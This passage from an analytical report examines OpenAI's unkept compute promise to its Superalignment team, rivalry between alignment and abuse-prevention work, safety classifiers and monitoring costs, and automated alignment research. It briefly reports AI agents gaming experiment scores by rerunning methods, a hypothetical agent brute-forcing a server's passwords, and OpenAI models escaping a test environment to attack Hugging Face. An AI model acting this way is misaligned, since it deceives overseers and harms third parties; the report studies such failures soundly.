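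Executives refused Superalignment's requests for more compute, which is stronger evidence that the team was left short than its low share is. A new team may use little compute because it has not yet designed its large experiments. OpenAI's plan also called for "vast amounts of compute" only after the team had built an automated alignment researcher to run on it, so a small share in the first year would have fitted the plan if the team had never asked for more.

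The team still published a paper in December 2023. It described experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one, a small-scale version of humans supervising a system smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute prevented the team's more ambitious projects. Outsiders cannot judge how much the world lost as a result, because the value of an experiment that nobody ran is a matter of opinion, and researchers tend to rate their own proposals highly.

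Five of the six people told Kahn that access to compute got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never came back to work at OpenAI, so the team lost the only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments about chips. The sixth said the trouble had existed from the beginning. Both accounts can be partly right, since a shortage that existed from the beginning could have worsened after November.

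The date of the shortage matters to the dispute with the abuse team because the employees who blamed effective altruism spoke to the Journal in November 2023. If the sixth person is right, the alignment researchers they resented were already short of compute. If the shortage mostly came later, Superalignment may have been doing fairly well when the employees complained, and its later troubles are little evidence of whether they were right at the time. The low figures for the team's whole life support the sixth person's account, but five people remembered it differently.

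When Leike resigned the following May, he gave his reasons publicly. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He also confirmed the central point of the anonymous accounts, writing that over the past few months his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do. He blamed products for this, and nothing in the statement suggests that he thought the abuse team had taken his team's computing.

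About 25 people remained on OpenAI's Superalignment team when the company told them it was closing the team and would reassign them internally. Their work may have continued, since Bloomberg reported that OpenAI would fold the group into its broader research. But the researchers lost their separate budget and a leader who reported on their behalf. Without that budget, it became much harder for anyone to check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

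Kahn's sources described how far the team fell short of 20% but gave no figure for what it received. Farrow and Marantz reported in 2026 that, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, the team received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed that the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. In the passage that thezvi reproduces, its denial covers only the claim about reserved hardware, so it is unclear whether the company also disputes the 1% to 2% figure.

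The shortage could be worse than the percentage alone shows, because the team's chips were older. Suppose the team had 2% of OpenAI's chips and every other chip did three times as much work per hour. The team would have had only about 0.7% of the company's processing capacity. If the four people had already allowed for the difference in quality, the percentage needs no further discount. Old machines may also have ruled out some experiments, since a team studying the newest models needs hardware that can run them.

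These accounts agree, but they are less independent than they seem. Tech Brew's figure of 1% to 2% comes from the New Yorker article it summarises. Some of Farrow and Marantz's four sources may be among Kahn's six. Nearly everyone who has described the shortage worked on or near the team and wanted it to have more. But those who spoke to Kahn in 2024 took a risk, because OpenAI had been making departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, but a researcher thinking of calling a journalist could not count on that. Leike's public statement also makes the general complaint hard to dismiss. The exact percentage is much less certain, because no one has published the records behind the four sources' estimate.

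### OpenAI's answers

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike by thanking him, saying that OpenAI's safety work had to match the stakes of each new model, and describing an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. They did not discuss compute. Their position is reasonable, and an executive who held it might refuse Superalignment's requests because he expected to learn more about safety from the next product, not because he cared only about revenue. But the approach abandoned much of what OpenAI had announced the previous July.

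That summer, in the *Letter to OpenAI* from Senator Brian Schatz's office, five American senators asked whether the company planned to honour its 20% commitment and what steps it would take. If it did not plan to, they asked what percentage of its compute went to AI safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company would continue to uphold the promise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Because Kwon had in effect said yes, OpenAI did not have to give the percentage.

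By then the promise had changed. Kwon described it as compute for "safety-related research" over multiple years. Altman went further in a post of 1 August 2024, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*. He wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its compute to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what the company had said in July 2023. But OpenAI had said then that the compute was for aligning superintelligence, and that Superalignment's work came on top of existing efforts against misuse and disinformation. On Altman's wording, chips that run a classifier to catch investment scams could count towards the 20%, so OpenAI could keep a promise about superintelligence by spending more on abuse prevention.

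Farrow and Marantz's reporting casts more doubt on the claim that executives had always meant the 20% for the whole company. They wrote that when Leike complained to Murati about the missing compute, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If the claim were true, she could have told him that the 20% did not belong to his team. Her reported answer makes more sense if both of them understood the promise as one made to his team. But this is a second-hand account of a private conversation, and Murati may have had a different conversation in mind or remember this one differently.

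### Testimony under oath

Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and funded much of its early work, claimed that its leaders had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves. People who had worked on safety at OpenAI testified under oath. But the Associated Press's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Superalignment's budget was relevant only as evidence of whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

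Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell to testify. She had worked at OpenAI on a team preparing for the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products while she was there. When OpenAI closed her team and Superalignment, it let their members look for other jobs in the company. Campbell found none that would let her do the work she wanted, and left. She told the jury that OpenAI would have difficulty achieving its mission without that kind of work.

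According to the summary, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both her team and Superalignment. That date is almost certainly too late for Superalignment, since journalists had reported its closure in May. Either she or the reporter probably confused the two closures. The mistake does not affect her main point, though testimony given two years later can be wrong about details even under oath.

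OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI required massive amounts of compute, such as the company obtained through its deals with Microsoft. The question suggests a good defence of commercial growth, that a company without products would have had little compute to share with anyone. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed the compute but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer makes sense for her own team, which worried about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI and could study that with very few chips. It does not fit Superalignment, whose leaders' whole plan depended on a great deal of compute.

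Sutskever also testified that Superalignment had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to the WIRED report *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He led the team, so his high opinion of it is unsurprising. Its long-term focus could also have put it at a disadvantage, since quarterly budget meetings tend to favour work with results in the next quarter.

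Campbell's and Sutskever's statements do not establish how much compute the team received. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, explained in a recorded deposition why the board might not have known either. She said that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. The jury sided with OpenAI after three weeks. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* explains that the jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI kept its word to its alignment researchers.

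### What different readings of the promise required

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, which adds up to 20%. It could also have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI's capacity was 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and triples every year. The company promised 20% of the compute it had secured "to date", so the pledge is fixed at 20 units and does not grow with the company. The table shows the share of OpenAI's capacity that would go to alignment each year under each schedule. In the last column, alignment gets 1 unit a year for three years and the remaining 17 in the fourth.

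| Year, starting in July 2023 | OpenAI's capacity | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit for three years, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Second | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Third | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full at 20 units a year, alignment would have received only 2% of the company's compute over the four years. Readers in 2023 who imagined a fifth of OpenAI working on superintelligence had a much larger commitment in mind. A fifth of all compute would be 20 units in the first year and 540 in the fourth, or 800 in all, forty times the 20 units that the least generous schedules require. Slower growth would narrow the gap but leave the first year's percentages unchanged.

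Superalignment lasted only ten months, so the promises should be tested against the first year. If the team received 1% to 2% of that year's 100 units, it had 1 to 2 units, at most a tenth of what it was due under either the promise of a fifth of everything or the promise of 20 units a year. It would also have received less than the promise of 5 units a year, though by a smaller margin. That amount would still be consistent with the schedule that left most of the compute until the end.

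Whether the team received 5 units a year depends on when the four people measured its share, since OpenAI's capacity would have been growing throughout the team's life. If they were describing the spring of 2024, when in this example the company was approaching a rate of 300 units a year, then 1% to 2% would be about 3 to 6 units a year, and the team might just have been receiving its 5. Kahn's sources do not rule this out, because they said only that the team never had anything close to 20% of the July 2023 capacity. The evidence most clearly contradicts the reading of a fifth every year.

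The schedule that saved most of the compute for the fourth year fits the first year's figures but not the closure of the team. The fourth year began in July 2026, more than two years after OpenAI had reassigned everyone who might have used those 17 units. A company that still meant to give Superalignment most of its promised compute in 2026 would hardly have dissolved the team in 2024. OpenAI could still keep the promise by July 2027 only if it covered safety work across the whole company. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI keeps it, because the company has not said what counts as safety work or how many units "secured to date" referred to.

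OpenAI could fairly point out that percentages are a poor measure for a company growing this fast. In the example, 2% of the fourth year's capacity is 54 units, far more than the 20 units that a fifth would have provided in 2023. Alignment researchers may therefore end up with much more compute than the original promise implied, even though their share is tiny. Whether that is enough depends on how fast their experiments' compute needs grow. If studying a new model takes compute in proportion to the model's size, a team whose compute doubles while the models grow tenfold will be able to do less each year.

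### What this does to the charge against effective altruism

Employees who said in 2023 that effective altruism had taken resources from abuse prevention could point to OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute to the Superalignment team. By the best available accounts, most of that compute never reached the team, so the team could not have taken that part from abuse prevention. If the alignment researchers were right that OpenAI kept its better hardware for work that made money, both groups lost out to that work.

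However, even a small share of OpenAI's computing could be worth a lot of money. If the promised 20% was worth a billion dollars, as Farrow and Marantz suggest, and that sum covered all four years, then 1% was worth about $12.5 million a year, enough to pay some forty investigators $300,000 each. This estimate is rough, and old chips are worth less than new ones. OpenAI also could not have turned chips directly into investigators, although it could have rented less computing capacity and hired some. The alignment researchers may have been right that they received a fraction of what the company had promised, but an investigator with a long queue of flagged accounts could still reasonably have envied their resources.

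The abuse team may also have lost executives' attention, prestige and potential recruits, none of which appear in a compute budget. Executives spent part of 2023 planning Superalignment, and publicity about a four-year effort to control superintelligence probably made alignment look like the most prestigious safety work at the company. The announcement urged successful machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to "make the switch". Some of them could instead have built classifiers or the automatic ban that OpenAI lacked, though few would have reviewed scam messages.

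OpenAI staffed Superalignment at its launch with the previous alignment team and researchers from other parts of the company. It did not say which teams those researchers left. The move took nothing from abuse prevention if they had all been training the next model, but if even two or three had been building tools to detect abuse, their absence would have weakened a small trust-and-safety operation within weeks, whether or not Superalignment ever received its chips.

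## The case that the two kinds of work support each other

AI companies say that alignment and abuse prevention share methods and back each other up. If they are right, an engineer who moves from fraud detection to alignment may still be helping to prevent abuse. OpenAI came close to making this argument in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two text-checking models that anyone can download, though it had not made it in 2023, when it told the Journal that effective altruism was not one of its values. The announcement describes the company's approach as "defense in depth". OpenAI trains its models to respond safely, and separate layers of software then look for unsafe requests and answers. Alignment researchers do much of the work on the training, and abuse teams rely heavily on the software. If one fails, the other may still catch the problem.

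Anthropic does not strictly separate the two kinds of work either. Its Safeguards Research Team built classifiers to stop people from getting help with weapons, and the company filed the announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), under "Alignment". Jan Leike, formerly of Superalignment, co-wrote *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a successor that needs less computing.

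AI companies have an interest in saying that work on long-term alignment and work on present abuse support each other, because then they don't have to explain how they choose between them. But several academics without a product to sell reached a similar view before ChatGPT existed.

### Researchers who reject the division

In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, Baum (2018) proposed three projects that both factions could share: persuading more AI researchers to care about their work's effects on society, technical research on safer designs, and policy that covers both periods. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide a mistake. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about present research, policies and collaborations because these could change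 how things turn out later, and that people worried about the present could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that the two labels combine four separate questions: whether the AI exists now or would have to be much more advanced, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Each question has a range of answers. An investment scam is near-term on all four and the loss of human control over a superintelligence is long-term on all four, but election manipulation is harder to place. Today's models can do it, its effects are uncertain, and a stolen election might change a country for decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such lasting effects of current systems because these effects belong to neither camp.

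The labels also lead people to argue about the wrong thing. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the danger now.

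That disagreement would remain without the labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that prioritizing extreme problems and prioritizing well-understood ones lead researchers to different work, and they suspect that this is a central cause of the split. They add that people also disagree about whether they owe more to those alive now, how fast AI will advance, and whether anyone can usefully work on systems that do not exist. A manager choosing between candidates from the two fields for one vacancy has to take a view on all of these questions, whatever the fields are called.

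Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest how people might work together without settling such questions. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Such agreements suit cases where the deeper dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is rules against AI-generated disinformation. One person may want these rules to protect the next election, and another because a misinformed society would handle advanced AI badly. They also suggest shared norms for publishing research that criminals could misuse. They argue that many of the supposed trade-offs are exaggerated.

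They acknowledge that such an agreement may collapse when circumstances change, and that it may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst result is agreement on a principle too vague to require anything. Altman's 2024 version of the 20% promise has this defect. It covered the whole company's safety work, so an abuse investigator and an alignment researcher could both welcome it without either knowing how many chips or colleagues to expect.

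This literature is better evidence about how the ideas relate than about how companies divide their budgets. Stix and Maas were writing about scholars who want to influence governments, and those scholars can sign a joint letter without either side giving up funding. The proposals to reconcile the two sides also came partly from institutes focused on long-term risk. Prunkl worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Maas at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Sætra, of Østfold University College in Norway, noted that some AI ethicists, including Gebru, were outraged by the attention existential risk received in 2023, and those ethicists would probably not have agreed that the trade-off was exaggerated.

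### How one technique serves both ends

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can serve both kinds of work. To train a chatbot not to help with fraud, a company writes a policy, collects relevant requests, such as one for a letter from an investment adviser who does not exist, and asks raters to prefer answers that follow the policy. To train the model to admit its mistakes rather than hide them, the company repeats these steps with a different policy and different requests. A researcher who finds a way to get more reliable ratings from tired raters therefore improves both kinds of training.

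Human judgments can also train the software that checks the model. OpenAI's internal tool Safety Reasoner takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

An older kind of classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, rather than from the policy itself, so when the policy changes, someone has to collect new examples and retrain it. Safety Reasoner reads the policy each time it classifies something, so OpenAI can update the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. If an investigator discovers a new scam, software could be looking for it within a week. The design doesn't limit policies to customers' behaviour, so one could also describe an AI agent that conceals what it has done. However, OpenAI found that classifiers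 trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform the ones that reason.

Anthropic's classifiers also begin with written rules, which list permitted and forbidden content. A model turns these rules into synthetic examples, and the classifiers learn from them. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), quotes the developers' claim that they can revise the rules to address new threats, including threats from misaligned models.

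Monitoring covers what a model does as well as what it writes. Suppose the log of an AI agent with command-line access shows it trying one password after another on a stranger's server. A monitor can flag the log without determining whether the customer asked for this. An employee then checks the customer's instructions. If the customer asked for a break-in, it is abuse and the company closes the account. If the customer asked for a price comparison, it is an alignment failure and researchers need to see it. Some cases will be both, as when a customer gives a vague order and the agent picks a criminal way to carry it out. Two separate monitoring systems would examine the same log twice, and the people running each might leave such mixed cases to the other. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers' copies of its Astra model use tools.

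The two kinds of work overlap heavily on today's models, but less when the work concerns only far more capable future systems or only individual cases of abuse. Superalignment's research on models too capable for human raters to evaluate would probably not have caught any fraudsters, and tracing a payment card through twenty accounts does not show researchers how to supervise a superintelligence.

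### What the checks cost in chips

OpenAI disclosed that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of "total compute" in some recent launches. It did not define the total, but most likely meant the compute needed to run the new product, because it gave the figure for particular launches rather than for the company. The share probably falls after a launch, because OpenAI often starts with stricter policies and heavy checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns the risks. Safety Reasoner also checks images and videos step by step as a model generates them, which may take a lot of compute.

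Anthropic has published figures for two versions of its safeguard classifiers. Anthropic reports that the 2025 version raised compute costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates the added cost from the length of 1,000 exchanges sampled from real traffic, not from measured chip use. Cunningham and colleagues concede that the expense and the refusals limited how widely Anthropic could use the system. The 2026 version adds about 1% to compute costs and flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

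Most of the saving came from having a classifier that needs little computing check every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a better classifier that needs more. In an intermediate version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The final version replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra computing. Superalignment had planned to look for traces of bad behaviour inside models, and probes are one way to do that, but here a probe reduced the computing needed to screen customers.

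The 1% is consistent with the other numbers Cunningham and colleagues report. They first built a single, more thorough classifier that used about 50% more computing than the 2025 system, then reduced its computing use by a factor of 40. That gives 23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40, or about 0.9%.

However, these classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the kind of misuse that worries effective altruists most. Fraud may take more resources to detect. A question about nerve agents is immediately suspicious, but a scammer's letter can read exactly like an honest adviser's, and the difference may appear only when someone compares twenty accounts. The percentages also exclude investigators' pay. Checking the models' own conduct takes resources too. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its monitoring of Astra uses significant computing power.

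A hypothetical example helps compare these percentages with alignment researchers' share of compute. A company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 to serve its customers, including checking their requests. Its alignment team gets 2 units, or 2%, the top of the range that people close to Superalignment gave for their team.

| Cost of the checks | Units spent answering customers | Units spent on checks | Alignment team's units |
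|---|---|---|---|
| 16% of the compute that serves customers | 50.4 | 9.6 | 2 |
| 23.7% on top of the compute for answers | 48.5 | 11.5 | 2 |
| 1% on top of the compute for answers | 59.4 | 0.6 | 2 |

By OpenAI's highest figure, the checks use almost five times as much compute as the alignment team, but by Anthropic's 2026 figure they use less than a third as much as the team. Depending on which safeguard the company runs, an alignment researcher could say that abuse prevention gets most of the safety compute, or an abuse investigator could say that alignment does.

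Going from the second row to the third frees 10.9 units of computing, more than five times the alignment team's allocation, but the team may receive none of it. The company can earn money by using that computing to serve customers, and it will probably do so. Abandoning the checks altogether would have a similar effect.

Serving capacity is also different from research capacity. A company needs enough chips for its busiest hour, spread over sites that can respond quickly, and it cannot make customers wait for an experiment to finish. Training a large model takes thousands of closely connected chips running for weeks without interruption. Chips that are idle only overnight can't do that, though they could run small experiments that can stop when demand rises. Executives can still move capacity, as OpenAI did for its image generator in 2025. They have the most freedom when they order new chips,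 so they have more choice over a year's budget than a week's.

### Engineers and investigators

An engineer who can train a linear probe to recognise a request for nerve agents can probably train one to recognise a model that is lying. The groups working on abuse and alignment both want her, but she can't spend the same month on both probes. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a report on AI agents that do alignment research, that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment and that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If so, engineers are scarcer than chips, at least at Anthropic. But if she builds a tool for training probes on any subject, both groups can use it, whereas a probe that works only for nerve agents doesn't help the alignment researchers.

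Investigators compete with alignment teams much less directly. Few alignment teams would want to hire a specialist in romance scams, who probably couldn't design a training run. The two groups compete mainly for money and permission to hire, and a company could ease that competition by spending more. The engineers also need the investigators' work, because software that applies a written policy can look for a new scam only after someone has noticed and described it.

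### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a limited version of the automated researcher that Superalignment had planned. In it, AI agents tried to reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included some that would concern an abuse team, such as obeying disguised harmful requests or revealing private information, as well as classic alignment problems such as deception and seeking power.

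For each fault, five agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and wrote up a method before seeing any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the agent's code and rejected any method that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one H200, a high-end AI chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents then read each other's scores and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours.

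Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the model's original performance and perfect performance. They used several tests for each fault and combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and then takes a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and none on another would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by excelling at only one test. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

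According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours and covered seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and therefore partly luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, and the human ideas closed 20%. Yet Anthropic says the agents' best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human one.

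A second experiment was closer to a company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%.

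These results apply to faults that people already know how to measure. An agent cannot improve its score on a danger for which no test exists, and most of the dangers that Superalignment worried about have no test. The agents also tried to cheat with 39 of their 1,601 methods, usually by rerunning an old method to get a higher score by chance.

An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost 5 × 48 × $4 = $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. The $960 pays for the computing that runs the agents, but not for the chips that train the small models, which 150 half-hour attempts would use for about 75 hours. A person who thinks of one method a day uses a chip for only half an hour, so more chips would not speed her up. The agents use 75 hours of chip time in two days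 and could use more.

If this approach spreads, alignment teams will need fewer people for each experiment and many more chips. They would compete less with abuse prevention for engineers and more with paying customers for hardware. Half-hour jobs on a single chip suit capacity that sits idle at night, though training a model as large as Opus does not. People would still have to build the tests and decide which faults are worth testing for. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that reduced flattery, political bias and compliance with some disguised harmful requests, so the abuse team may benefit from automation too, although it will not replace investigators who work out who is behind a cluster of accounts.

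### Attention and time before a launch

A group can accept that the two kinds of work are compatible and still object to how attention is divided. AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on present harms, takes long-term risks seriously in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) but objects that superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models urgently need governing. Executives' attention is also limited, so a chief executive who spends an hour on superintelligence has one hour less for scams, even if the same classifier serves both kinds of work. But a launch meeting can consider both kinds of risk when one set of tests covers them, and an incident can make executives take an interest in monitoring that they had ignored for years.

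Time before a launch is easier to share as long as the tests go well. One group can look for fraud while the other looks for deception, on separate copies of the model. But if both find a problem, they have to fix the same model, and their repairs can interfere. Chen and colleagues warn that reducing one fault can worsen another. In their experiment on Opus 4.8, they therefore had the agent work on all ten faults together and rejected any method that made one significantly worse. The small models also became worse at following instructions after treatment for each of the ten faults, by around ten points in several cases, though no drop was large enough to disqualify the method. A product manager would notice a drop of that size and might allow only one of the two repairs.

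OpenAI checks heavily at launch partly to give itself time to learn how people will misuse a product. It can start with strict rules and expensive checks, then relax them as it learns. This helps more with abuse, which shows up in the traffic, than with a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm.

### When the two compete

The two kinds of work compete whenever they need the same limited resource and cannot share it. They compete for chips when customers want more than the company can serve, because every check or experiment then displaces a paying request. They compete for engineers' time when the work is specific to one group, and for training time when the launch date is fixed.

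A company can also make the two kinds of work compete by how it words a promise. In the 100-unit example, Altman's version of the 20% promise would be 20 units. If checks on customers count toward the promise, they supply 9.6 of those units, and each further unit of checking reduces what the company must still give to the other work it covers, including alignment. A classifier that used more computing would bring the company closer to keeping its promise than an equally effective one that used less. Separate promises for the two kinds of work would remove that conflict without any change in the technology.

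The two kinds of work conflict most plainly under a hiring cap. If executives allow the safety departments ten new people this year and seven are alignment researchers, only three can be investigators. Better classifiers may shorten the investigators' queue, but somebody still has to read the remaining cases. A fixed payroll would be harsher, because a researcher on a million-dollar package would displace three investigators at $300,000 each instead of one.

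## What staff numbers, publications and disclosures show

No AI company appears to have published how many investigators and how many alignment researchers it employs, although doing so could settle much of the argument. The public figures come from a former employee, a director's court testimony, journalists and a stock-market filing, and they measure different things. Most concern OpenAI and Anthropic.

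### OpenAI's headcounts

Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, gave an early estimate of its safety staff after the Superalignment team closed. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 remained in August 2024. Goldman names ten of those who left, including Sutskever, Leike and John Schulman, another of the company's founders, so readers can check most of the roughly 14 departures but not the original 30.

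Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned toward products, and did not blame the abuse team. He said some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. He counted departures but did not mention replacements, so his figures may make the decline look steeper than it was. Because researchers who resign can continue their work elsewhere, OpenAI's loss is also poor evidence of how much alignment work the industry as a whole was paying for. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the ten, later helped run Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers, and Leike also joined Anthropic.

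In the spring of 2026, The Verge's live blog of the trial in Musk's lawsuit gave a much larger figure, in an entry headed *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. The entry covers testimony about the company's safety staff by Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. He said the safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations, the preparedness team applies OpenAI's framework for the most serious risks, the alignment team helps train models in line with human values, and the model policy team writes the Model Spec, a document on how the models should behave. Other teams focus on investigations. Asked about the closure of Superalignment and of a team on readiness for AGI, Kolter said other teams were doing some of that research.

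Kolter was under oath, but he was also a director of the company on trial, and "some of that research" could mean most of it or very little. The entry gives no number for any one group, so either 20 or 80 of the 200 might be investigators, the group that the employees in 2023 most wanted to see grow.

Kokotajlo's figure of 16 safety staff at OpenAI and Kolter's figure of 200, given less than two years later, cover different groups. Kokotajlo counted people who worked on AI that did not yet exist and left out colleagues who worked on the safety of current models, while Kolter counted both. The figures therefore do not show that OpenAI's safety staff grew more than twelvefold. By Kokotajlo's definition, the 2026 figure could be higher or lower than 16.

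### The same 200 people, counted four ways

In an invented example, a company has 200 safety staff in groups like Kolter's: 50 on alignment, 20 on preparedness, 20 on model policy, 70 on safety systems and 40 on investigations. On the alignment team, 35 people train current models to follow instructions and 15 study systems that nobody has built. On the safety systems team, 40 people build filters against misuse by customers and 30 test how new models behave.

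| Definition | Long-term alignment | Abuse prevention |
|---|---|---|
| People on the team with the matching name | 50 | 40 |
| People whose daily work concerns only that problem | 15 | 80 |
| People whose work would help with that problem | 100 | 80 |
| The same, plus 300 contractors who review flagged messages | 100 | 380 |

The second row counts only the 15 people who study future systems as alignment staff and groups those who build filters with the investigators. The third row counts preparedness and the 30 testers with the whole alignment team. Abuse prevention has more than five times as many people as alignment in the second row, but alignment has more in the third, so an alignment researcher and an investigator could each truthfully complain that the other side has more people.

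Even the third row depends on which column preparedness staff are counted in. A specialist who tests whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon is studying misuse by a customer, as abuse teams do. An effective altruist might fund the same job because a pandemic could kill billions. Moving the 20 preparedness staff to the other column changes the count from 100 versus 80 to 80 versus 100.

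A critic of effective altruism should probably count them as long-term work, because the complaint was that fear of catastrophe had drawn attention away from ordinary fraud. A critic who thinks companies study hypothetical machines and ignore their customers should count them as work on abuse. Neither choice is wrong, but switching between them during an argument makes it possible to support almost any conclusion.

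### What a reorganisation changes

Team counts also go out of date quickly. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist. A count based on team names would have wrongly included all seven as alignment researchers, because OpenAI had created the team to promote its mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, not to train models to behave as intended.

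OpenAI's older AGI readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI, closed in 2024. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research departments under a new vice president, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Such a merger makes it hard to say who counts as safety staff. A researcher who spends three days a week making a model better at mathematics and two making it more honest might be counted as one safety employee, two-fifths of one, or none.

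OpenAI next disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, according to an August Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Senior staff on existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of a planned public share sale.

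OpenAI then denied disbanding its preparedness team. A spokesperson said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) added that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed preparedness, which Engadget understood to be the only change. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It also pointed out that the two sides agree on the arrangement but disagree about whether three groups of specialists with separate leaders still make up a team.

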